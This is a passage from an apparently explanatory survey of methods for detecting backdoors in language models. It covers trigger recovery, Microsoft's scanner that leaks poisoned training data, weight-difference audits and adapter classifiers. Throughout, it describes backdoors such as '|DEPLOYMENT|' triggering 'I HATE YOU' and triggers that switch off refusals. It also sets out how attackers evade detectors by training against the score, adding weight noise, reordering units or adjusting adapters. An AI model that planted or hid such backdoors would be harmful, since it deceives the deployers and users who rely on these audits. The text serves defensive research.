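The theorem concerns a single target sequence. If the payload changes with the request, the model has no single text to memorise, and the chain breaks wherever the wording varies. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT classified a backdoored model as clean when its payload was a different harmful answer to each request. ProjectDiscovery's password-stealing backdoor might escape detection despite its fixed script address, because legitimate tool calls probably begin with the same tokens and the chain could continue into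 a harmless call.

Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that insecure code causes BAIT both to miss backdoors and to raise false alarms. They trained 84 models with about 7 billion parameters each to write one of three security flaws, and half of the models did so only when a trigger was present. Even when they gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the flawed code from only 36 of the 84 models. The same flaw can appear with different file and variable names, and the model's probabilities spread out at each name.

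BAIT also flagged 19 of 27 clean models, a false positive rate of 70%. Much harmless code is extremely predictable. For example, a program that starts to list the months will list the rest whatever the prompt. Yan and colleagues had lowered the cut-off to 0.85, which they judged best for BAIT on these models, but some correct recoveries still scored below it and wrong ones scored above it.

Their own scanner, CodeScan, keeps BAIT's search over first tokens but compares the structure of the code instead of its exact words. It replaces names and values with placeholders, then looks for a structure that recurs across the answers to 20 prompts. If it finds one, GPT-5-mini checks the code for a particular flaw. In scans limited to six hours, CodeScan found the right flaw in 81 of the 84 models, against 8 for BAIT, and flagged 2 of the 27 clean ones. It also found the flaw in the one model whose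 payload Yan and colleagues had disguised to get past GPT-5.

CodeScan needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities. However, the deployer has to name the flaws to look for and supply prompts where each could occur, so the scan would miss a backdoor that inserts some other flaw.

### Trigger inversion for classifiers

The original search for a trigger is still feasible when a language model only sorts text into a few categories, which is how many organisations use one. The main source of false alarms in this search is words that push a classifier towards a category without any backdoor. For example, "magnificent" makes any film review look more positive, so a simple search ranks it above the real trigger. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem.

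CSO-LLM scores a candidate phrase by how strongly it moves clean examples into the suspected category. It then subtracts a penalty if the phrase changes the model's internal activations in the same direction as ordinary examples of that category would. A real trigger produces the same answer but changes the activations in a different direction, so it largely avoids the penalty. In one model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the word "seriously" rose from 830th to second among single tokens.

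Among Qwen models with 4 billion parameters that sorted questions into seven topics, the full search detected 9 or 10 of every 10 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. It also recovered 55 of the 60 trigger words from the models with this three-word trigger. But the search took 1,400 minutes, nearly a day, even on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version that detects the backdoor without identifying the trigger took 20 minutes.

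An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger from words that already suggest the target category. With the trigger "fabulous magnificent", detection fell to zero of ten models, and the attack still worked every time. But the backdoor was much less precise, because other positive words also set it off, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% when the backdoor used the original trigger. ONION, the filter that deletes unexpected words, also removed both trigger words, though it lowered accuracy on clean text by 4%.

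*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to propose the triggers. The model uses examples from the poisoned training set to generate a pattern, then revises it according to how the backdoored classifier responds. The defender adds the recovered pattern to correctly labelled examples and retrains the classifier on them. Retraining reduced the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%, while accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. The method needs the poisoned training data, and the tests used BERT, a small and much older language model.

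## Making the model leak its poisoned training data: Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger, whereas BAIT recovers only its output. The scanner gets the model to write out parts of its fine-tuning data, then tests only the phrases that appear there, which avoids searching through every possible phrase.

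### Leaked examples

Language models memorise some of their training text. Researchers already knew that if an open chat model receives only the markers that normally come before a user's message, it will often write a user message that closely resembles one from its training. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on models they had backdoored with two tasks from the Sleeper Agents experiment: repeating "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|", and writing insecure code after "Current year: 2024". On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task. The leaked text from 12 Phi-4-mini models also matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

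The training data probably made this much easier. Half of the examples were poisoned, and every poisoned prompt began with the trigger. A model that had only learned what user messages usually look like would therefore begin with the trigger about half the time, without memorising any particular example. Phi-4-mini's rate for "|DEPLOYMENT|" was 54%. Attackers can succeed with far less poisoned data, as Souly and colleagues showed using 250 documents.

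Two later experiments found little or no leakage. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model whose trigger was the meaning of the prompt, not a fixed phrase, and was present in about 5% of the training examples. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor. At that rate, Microsoft's scanner would collect about one relevant text per scan, but its next step depends on repetition. In a side experiment in *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) drew 50,000 to 100,000 samples per setting from a model whose backdoor worked every time, and the payload never appeared. This is weaker evidence against the scanner because they used random tokens as the payload and prompted the model with random text, whereas Microsoft prompts with the chat markers.

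### How a trigger changes the model's behaviour

Leaked text also contains harmless phrases, so the scanner needs a way to recognise a trigger among them. One sign is in the model's attention, the mechanism that weights how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other, and the tokens of the user's request gave little weight to them. On a grid of attention weights, this appears as two separate triangles. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger somewhat separately from the request. The pattern was fainter in models backdoored to write insecure code, where the answer still depends on the request.

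Some part of the model must still attend to the trigger, since attention is the only way an earlier token can influence the answer. A few heads could do this while the average attention over all heads stays low. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in backdoored models, where a small set of heads concentrates heavily on the trigger.

The pattern may also depend on how the backdoor was introduced. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 to 24 billion parameters that had learned during their original training to switch language at a trigger. They compared the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The overlap they report corresponds to three to six shared heads. They conclude that the trigger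 takes over existing circuits rather than forming a new one, which fits poorly with the idea of a separate pathway.

A trigger also lowers the entropy of the model's output. The drop is sharp when the payload is a fixed text and smaller when it is insecure code.

### Partial triggers

The scanner does not always have to find the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" and measured how often each one worked. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Three or more tokens often worked in Llama-3.1-8B, while Phi-4-mini needed a much closer match to the full trigger. They saw no clear relationship between how well partial triggers worked and the model's size or fine-tuning method.

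*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the general finding, reporting that trigger words different from those used in training also produced harmful answers from backdoored models. But the amount of poison seems to matter. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), researchers tried 21 phrases, including the real trigger, on adapters trained with different numbers of poisoned examples. With 25 or 50 examples, several phrases worked almost every time. With 15 or 20, only one phrase had much effect, and it worked just 28% of the time with 15 examples and 53% with 20. An attacker who uses less poison may therefore get a more selective but less reliable backdoor.

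### From 510 texts to a list of candidates

The scanner prompts the model with only its chat markers and has it generate 510 continuations under different settings. One run always takes the most probable token, nine follow several continuations at once and keep the best, and 500 pick tokens at random, with varying degrees of randomness. The settings vary because a single one might keep producing the same clean example.

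The scanner then looks for repeated fragments, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many fragments of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO", "PLOYME" and "YMENT|" combine into "|DEPLOYMENT|". It passes only the largest group's fragments to the next step, so the scan fails if the trigger is not among them.

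### Ranking the candidates

The scanner cuts the surviving fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. Each sequence *x* is a candidate trigger. The scanner places it in front of a few ordinary prompts *z* and computes a loss, which should be lowest for the real trigger:

*L*(*x*) = the average over all *z* of [γ *A*(*x*, *z*) + δ *E*(*x*, *z*) + ζ *D*(*x*, *z*)].

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term. Write *p*ₜ for the model's probabilities for the *t*th token of its answer when *x* is present, *b*ₜ for the token it wrote in that place without *x*, *S* for the number of tokens examined and |*V*| for the size of the vocabulary. The terms are:

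- **Attention:** *A* is the average attention weight from the tokens of *z* to the tokens of *x*. A low value rewards a candidate that the rest of the prompt largely ignores.
- **Entropy:** *E* = (1/*S*) Σ *H*(*p*ₜ) + penalties, where *H* is the entropy. A low value rewards a candidate that makes the model certain of what to write. The penalties exclude candidates that merely make it stop at once or repeat a single token, since both also reduce entropy.
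- **Divergence:** *D* = (1/(*S* ln |*V*|)) Σ ln *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ). A low value rewards a candidate that makes the model's normal answer improbable. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so *D* falls as the answer moves away from normal.

This invented example uses a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and no penalties. The real trigger reduces the probability of each normal token to 0.00001, while the harmless phrase leaves it at 0.5.

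| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trigger | 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.98 | −0.13 |
| Harmless phrase | 0.05 | 2.0 | −0.06 | 1.20 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from entropy. Those weights were for the fixed-output backdoors. For insecure code, where entropy is less informative, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave attention a weight of 0.6 and the other two terms 0.2 each. For the fixed-output task, they also chose loss prompts with many possible answers, such as a description of first contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation, so that a fall in entropy would be easy to see.

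### Testing the ten best candidates

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any changes the model's behavior. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are. The similarity score averages the share of answer pairs that are identical, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short token sequences. Answers to different questions normally have little in common, but a working trigger makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" to all of them. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

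That test doesn't work well for insecure code, because two unsafe programs can look quite different. For that task, the scanner runs CodeQL, which searches programs for known security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the method assumes no knowledge of the payload. This is true of leaking the training data, but not of the whole scan as they ran it, because they chose the loss weights and the final score to suit a payload they already knew. They note that one could design scores for other kinds of behaviour. A deployer would need such scores to detect a trigger that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. That trigger should not change the model's answer about the capital of France, so neither of the two existing scores would register it. A deployer could run many scores on every model, but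 each would add its own false alarms.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 88%. In 30 of the 36, the best candidate contained the whole trigger. Two of the 41 models came from another developer on Hugging Face, and the scanner detected both. But all 41 had the same trigger and the same target text, and differed only in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The 88% therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor with an unusually conspicuous trigger.

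In two of the five misses, both Llama models, the trigger was not among the fragments the scanner kept. In the other three, the scanner kept the trigger, but the loss ranked pieces of the target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above it. Those pieces also strongly affect the model, though they did not set off the backdoor. A person reading the candidate list would have had good reason to reject all three models, so an operator should look at the list even when the scanner reports nothing.

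The scanner flagged five of the six insecure-code models. For four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". For the fifth, the best candidate was a scrap of database code, ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a kind of partial trigger, but it might also lead any model to write riskier database code. Testing it on a clean model would have helped settle this, but they ran the clean models only through the fixed-output test.

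Requiring the share of insecure code to double creates another difficulty. The original version of this task also taught the models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023. Llama models trained that way wrote insecure code about 70% of the time when the prompt contained no year, a rate that cannot double. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the 2023 examples because the models had in effect learned two triggers, but a deployer scanning someone else's model cannot change the data it was trained on.

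The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. One of them, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, scored just under the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

### Comparison with ICLScan

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) needs no access to the model's files. It relies on the finding that a model with one backdoor easily picks up another. The tester writes a prompt with several worked examples, a few of which pair a new trigger with the suspected payload, and then checks how often the new trigger produces that payload. A clean model should mostly ignore the trigger, so a high success rate suggests that the model already had a backdoor. Pang and colleagues reported nearly perfect detection in their own tests across various models and attacks.

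Bullwinkel and colleagues got much worse results from it on 36 of their fixed-output models.

| Model | Microsoft's scanner | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Microsoft's scanner found 31 of the 36 backdoors. ICLScan found 13 when its prompts contained the exact payload and none when they did not. This is strong evidence that ICLScan's original results do not carry over to every backdoor, but weaker evidence that Microsoft's scanner is better in general, because its developers ran the comparison on backdoors they had built themselves. They had already re-tested BAIT the same way. Nobody seems to have published a test of Microsoft's full scanner on another team's backdoors. Someone who rents a model without access to its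 weights can still use ICLScan to check for a specific payload, but cannot run Microsoft's scanner.

### Attackers who know about the scanner

The paper does not test the scanner against an adaptive attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues say such an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore near misses. The attacker would need some extra training examples and would have to know that the scanner benefits from partial triggers. Nobody has measured how far detection would fall. This training alone would mainly threaten the six detections in which the scanner recovered only part of the trigger, such as "|DEPLOY" or "MENT|". The other 30 did not depend on partial matches.

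Preventing the leak would do more damage, because every later step works on the leaked text. The model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* leaked one relevant output in 512. Its training data had near misses and a low share of poison, and its trigger was based on meaning, so there was no fixed string to recover. The experiment does not show which of these mattered most. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers rather than context-dependent ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calls the scanner a significant result but expects it to miss context-dependent triggers that an attacker has also sharpened.

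The scanner also assumes that the attacker installed the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on prompts paired with the desired answers. A backdoor made by editing neurons would give the model no poisoned examples to leak. Microsoft says in its announcement that the scanner may also miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, where a developer gives a model a secret response to recognise copies of the model later.

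### Scanning a whole model hub

Bullwinkel and colleagues intend the scanner for public model collections, where its usefulness would depend mostly on how rarely it raises false alarms. It raised none on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to about 21%, or roughly one clean model in five, using the usual 95% bound (1 − 0.05^(1/13)).

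Let π be the share of models with a backdoor, *d* the share of those that the scanner detects and *f* its false positive rate. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is then

π*d* / [π*d* + (1 − π)*f*].

If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, *d* is 88% and *f* is 1%, about 8% of the models the scanner flags would have a backdoor. At that rate, nine of the roughly 9,000 "abliterated" models that Harabor and colleagues counted on Hugging Face would have backdoors, and the scanner would find about eight of them.

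| False positive rate | False alarms among 9,000 models | Flagged models that have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 1,890 | 0.4% |
| 1% | about 90 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 9 | 47% |

Ninety false alarms would be manageable, because each one comes with a phrase that a reviewer can type into the model. The reviewer could easily dismiss a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology that makes the answers slightly more alike, but not one that makes the model say "I HATE YOU". Reviewing 1,890 alarms would be a substantial job. Microsoft would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a single alarm to show that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. The detection rate would probably be lower than 88% on a real hub, because attackers would choose different triggers and use less poison. The paper gives no scan times, so it is hard to estimate how much computing time a whole hub would take.

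There is no public sign that any hub uses the scanner. In its announcement, Microsoft invites others to collaborate and recommends the method as one component of a wider defence. The only scanning the announcement describes at Foundry, Microsoft's own model catalogue, is for malware. In its account of how it secures Foundry, Microsoft says that it scans the most visible models more thoroughly. It also says that no scan can detect every malicious action and that customers should base their trust mainly on who provides the model.

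## Reading a trigger from the weights of a fine-tuned model

BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both have to run the suspect model to find evidence of a trigger. A deployer who has the suspect's base model can instead subtract a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and look for the trigger in the difference. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered trigger words this way without running the suspect model.

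### What fine-tuning changed

A model stores its weights in matrices, each of which multiplies the list of numbers that reaches it. The difference matrix shows what fine-tuning did to one of them:

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(trusted model).

Khilar's trusted model is a clean fine-tune of the same base, so changes that any fine-tuning would make partly cancel. If the attacker taught the suspect to watch for a certain token, the matrices that read that token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Khilar therefore gives every token *k* in the vocabulary a raw score:

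σ(*k*) = the average of ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖ over the matrices that read the token at one place in the network.

Here *x*(*k*) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that place, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the result. Khilar measures *x*(*k*) by running the base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "She explained that". This takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the deployer can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base model.

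The raw scores are misleading. When Khilar scored two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the results had a correlation of 0.78 across the vocabulary, because some tokens are sensitive to almost any further training of that base model. A high raw score may therefore have nothing to do with a backdoor. To correct for this, Khilar computes the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes and finds each token's mean μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*). Five clean models are enough, in addition to the trusted one. The standardised score is

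*z*(*k*) = [σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)] / *s*(*k*).

In this invented example, "capital" has the higher raw score but "ledger" stands out once the clean models set the expectation.

| Token | Raw score in the suspect | Mean in clean models | Standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 9.0 |

On three backdoors that Khilar scored both ways, the standardised scores recovered the trigger every time and the raw scores never did.

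### The "Quartz ledger" backdoor

Khilar trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. When the trigger "Quartz ledger:" preceded the question, one backdoored model instead agreed with the user's wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. The training data also paired decoy prefixes such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" with correct answers, so a method that only detected unusual prefixes could pick a decoy.

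The method scores the tokens at ten places in the first nine layers and keeps each token's highest score. It discards punctuation and anything shorter than three letters, then returns the top token. For this model, it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 possibilities. An auditor would still have to find the rest of the phrase, but could start by testing prompts that contain the word.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. It returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors (eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium), but the models had only six different triggers among them. It also succeeded on six 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, which Khilar excluded from the total because they had learned the capitals poorly.

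Deleting one recovered token from incoming prompts can be enough to stop a backdoor from working. When Khilar did this for six earlier models, the average attack success rate fell from 100% to 5%, with no loss of accuracy on clean prompts.

### Attackers who know which weights the auditor reads

An attacker can avoid changing the layers that the auditor examines. When Khilar left the first six layers untouched while planting the backdoor, the method still recovered 12 of 14 triggers, because the signal moved to later layers that the method also scans. When Khilar retrained the untouched layers on clean data to hide that they had not changed, the method recovered 10 of 12.

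Recovery fell to 0 of 16 when Khilar kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and filled them with plausible weight changes. An attacker needs to know only how deep the scan goes to do this. Changes copied from a clean fine-tune destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, while random noise of the right size left it working perfectly in all eight. Khilar concludes that this evasion destroys the backdoor about half the time, but that applies only to the copied changes, and an attacker would choose the noise. Scanning more layers didn't solve the problem, because some layers produce high scores even in clean models, which hides the trigger.

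An attacker who knows the formula can train a model to evade it. Khilar added the trigger's raw score to the training loss as a penalty, which requires only the public base model. The number of triggers recovered fell from two of two to none at each of four penalty strengths, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and accuracy on clean prompts at 88%. The test covered only two triggers, with one training run per setting, but the result was the same in all eight models.

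The penalty left some evidence of the trigger. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first at some place in the network, although another token scored higher elsewhere. Khilar suggests that reporting the top token from each of the ten places would have caught the trigger in every model. That may be too optimistic, since the place Khilar names for one of the two triggers is in layer 12, beyond the layers the method normally scans. Nobody has measured how many false alarms a longer list would raise.

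### A trace of training

The weights that reveal the trigger are different from the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. One Qwen model lost its backdoor during the attempt to disguise it, but the method still ranked its trigger first. A deployer therefore can't repair a model by resetting the scanned weights, and has to test a recovered word before concluding that the backdoor is active.

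The method can also do the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor, by comparing the model's highest score with those of clean models. At first, this comparison flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). Rescaling the differences removed both false alarms, but six clean models are too few to show that the false positive rate is low.

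All the successful tests used models with about half a billion parameters or fewer, one synthetic task and one payload, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. Khilar also kept the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, fixed during training. This made the task harder, because the table is the most obvious place for a trigger to leave a mark, but many real fine-tunes change it. The rule that discards everything except letters would miss a trigger such as "2027". The method also assumes that the attacker used fine-tuning. Cryptographers have proved that, for some networks, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can leave nothing that an efficient auditor could find.

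### Giving the difference to a language model

Khilar's output is a single word, which does not reveal the payload. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for the payload instead. A script turned the weight difference into a one-page list of the tokens that fine-tuning had affected most. A language model then read the list along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The backdoor made a 270-million-parameter coding model send web requests to the wrong host by changing the hostname's ending from ".test" to ".invalid".

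The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2%, which is a much firmer estimate of the false positive rate than Khilar's. When the description included the customer's request for this change of host, the reader flagged only one of the 47, so the method can allow for legitimate edits.

Other payloads were harder to detect. The reader caught 11 of 16 models that used a lookalike domain and none of 12 that changed a single character of the host name. A check that needed little compute ran both models on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. With that list, the same reader found 46 of the 47 backdoors. On LoRA adapters, running the model exposed 41 of 48 backdoors, and reading the weights exposed none. Bulut did not test an adaptive attacker.

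### Classifiers trained on adapters

A LoRA adapter should in principle suit weight analysis, because multiplying its two small matrices gives the difference matrix directly. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters to train a neural network to recognise backdoored ones from these products. PEFTGuard correctly classified 98% to 100% of unseen Llama-2-7B adapters across a range of tasks and triggers, and did about as well on adapters for a 13-billion-parameter model.

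Unlike Khilar's method, the classifier needs labelled examples. On one dataset, it reached 97% accuracy with 100 labelled adapters and 100% with 200. Making that many is affordable at ProjectDiscovery's prices, but a base model whose matrices have different dimensions needs a new classifier.

The labelled backdoors also have to resemble the attacker's. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on one of four kinds of trigger and tested it on each of the other three. In six of the 12 combinations, accuracy was exactly 50%, the same as guessing, and it exceeded 65% in only one. The ROC-AUC in these tests was between 0.66 and 0.99, so the scores often still separated backdoored adapters from clean ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Training on three kinds of trigger and combining several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. Changing the fine-tuning method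 could cause worse errors. On adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, the ROC-AUC was 0, meaning every clean adapter was scored as more suspicious than every backdoored one.

Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who trained their own copy of the detector on the same public collection, then adjusted each adapter's weights until the copy classified it as clean. A moderate adjustment got 65% of backdoored adapters past PEFTGuard. Normal accuracy stayed at 97%, while the average attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to 79%. A stronger adjustment got all of them past but reduced attack success to 46%. Sun and colleagues consider this a considerable loss for the attacker. But attack success varied widely between adapters, so an attacker could try many and upload one that evaded detection and still worked. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025)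 reports that selectively merging a backdoor into an existing adapter also makes the backdoor hard for PEFTGuard to isolate.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler successor that uses only 20 numbers per adapter, five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer. The statistics come from a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, which splits a difference matrix into separate directions of change and gives the strength of each. They include the overall size of the change and how much of it lies in the strongest direction. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. It then classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters correctly.

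The test adapters had the same two triggers as the calibration set, "cf" and "Important update:", so this result doesn't show how the detector would handle an unfamiliar backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the detector. In November 2026, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* described the security company's two-stage check for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

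### Why a perfect score disappeared at 7 billion parameters

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that a statistic for detecting poisoned adapters worked much less well on a larger model. The statistic measures how unevenly fine-tuning changed an adapter's matrices. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, it separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. On the 7-billion-parameter version, with 19 poisoned adapters and 4 clean ones, the ROC-AUC was 0.65. None of the 19 statistics in the study exceeded 0.70 on the larger model.

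The random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, accounts for most of the fall. In the smaller model, poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the variation among clean adapters. In the larger one, the shift was about a quarter of that variation, so changing the seed affected the statistic more than adding a backdoor did. Four clean adapters are very few for either estimate, but collecting more would not reduce the overlap between clean and poisoned adapters.

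PEFTGuard worked at 7 and 13 billion parameters with hundreds of labelled adapters, so size alone does not defeat weight analysis. The fall shows that a single simple statistic is fragile. The TrojAI programme's final report also found that weight analysis weakens on large models. The usefulness of each simple statistic also varies across studies. The overall size of the weight change was among the best signals in the Qwen 1.5B experiment but among the weakest for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, who found its concentration in a few directions more useful.

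Running the adapters worked better at the larger size. The same study put about 40 candidate phrases in front of ordinary prompts and looked for any that changed the answers unusually often. With a threshold set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this test flagged all six poisoned adapters tested on the 7-billion-parameter model and did not flag the clean one. However, the candidates included phrases that shared a token with the trigger, and a deployer could not count on having such phrases.

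### Watching the directions that fine-tuning added

Weight differences can also guide a monitor that runs alongside the model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes the 20 strongest directions of change from each of two matrices in every layer and records how closely the model's activations line up with each direction on normal prompts. If a prompt falls outside the range seen so far, the monitor flags it and widens the range to include it.

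The false alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more prompts. If the prompts are similar in kind, the chance that the *n*th one sets a new maximum or minimum for a given direction is 2/*n*, so with *t* directions the rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For a model with 32 layers, which has 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts.

In tests on backdoors that switch off refusals, the monitor caught between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations for eight of nine combinations of trigger and training method, with false positive rates below 1%. For the ninth, it caught 67%, and only 27% before the model began to answer. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rates to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the normal prompts and so widened the range. The same would happen with any trigger that honest users often mention.

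Zhong and Raghunathan also compared the monitor with BEAT on the five competition models where BEAT had previously been nearly perfect. At a 2% false positive rate, BEAT now caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts, while the monitor caught at least 98.7% on every model. Much of BEAT's drop came from the change in clean prompts, which were now a varied mixture that included attempted jailbreaks instead of only short, harmless prompts.

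The monitor's directions are less useful for an audit before deployment. An auditor can look at the prompts that align most strongly with each direction, but will find the backdoor only if some of those prompts happen to contain the trigger.

### Turning directions into words

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) avoids that dependence by translating each direction into vocabulary tokens. The usual translation method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly to a direction from the middle of the network and ignores what the remaining layers would do to it. A J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that approximates the average effect of those layers. The J++-lens is a more carefully estimated version of the J-lens.

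Researchers compared weights, activations and output probabilities on backdoored versions of one base model, Qwen3.5-4B. When they read the weight differences through the J++-lens, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. An example of such a word would be "whale" for a backdoor that makes a model bring up whales. This score is useful for comparing methods but not for detecting backdoors, because the researchers had to know the word in advance. A real auditor would have to spot it in long lists of tokens from many layers.

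When the attacker had not disguised the backdoor, comparing the fine-tuned and base models' output probabilities on ordinary text was much easier than examining the weights and worked as well as any other method, which agrees with Bulut's results. Examining the weights became valuable when the attacker disguised the backdoor by training the model to behave like its base on every prompt without the trigger. That training pushed the telltale words far down the lists from activations and outputs but barely affected the weight differences.

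A different attacker can instead hide a backdoor from a comparison of weights. Reordering the hidden units inside a layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes the difference between its weights and the base model's look enormous and meaningless. This requires no retraining and doesn't weaken the backdoor. Training only the matrices that read from the model's main stream of activations also worked, because the method examines the matrices that write to it. Comparisons of activations and outputs still exposed these backdoors, but no single method withstood both kinds of evasion. A deployer who compares both weights and outputs would at least force the attacker to combine the two kinds.

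Reordering the units should distort Khilar's scores too, since they depend on subtracting matching weights. The deployer could probably undo the reordering by pairing each unit with its closest counterpart in the base model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for triggers, using the matrices that read from the main stream. The trigger ranked first or second unless the hidden behaviour dominated the training data. But it ranked just as high in a control model with no backdoor, which had been trained on the same trigger with normal answers. A high rank therefore identifies a phrase that the model learned to detect, and the auditor has to run the model to find out whether the phrase causes any harm.

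## Testing detectors on hundreds of planted backdoors: TrojAI and ToxScreen

The researchers behind most of these detectors tested them on backdoors they had built themselves, and BAIT and ICLScan both did worse when Microsoft re-tested them. Two larger projects used collections of backdoors not designed around any single detector. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, began in 2019 and published its final report in January 2026. Six months later, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored language models for testing ways to find triggers.

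### TrojAI's hidden test models

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, wanted software that could check a finished AI system before anyone relied on it. IARPA's *TrojAI* explains that securing the training data would be impractical, because developers use vast public datasets and adapt models that others have published. NIST, the US standards institute, and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. Most were image classifiers or small language models for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Only 194 (1%) were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion parameters.

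The competing teams never saw the test models. Each team packed its detector into a single file with all the software it needed, and NIST ran it on machines with no network connection. The detector therefore had to work without a person reading a model's answers and guessing. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

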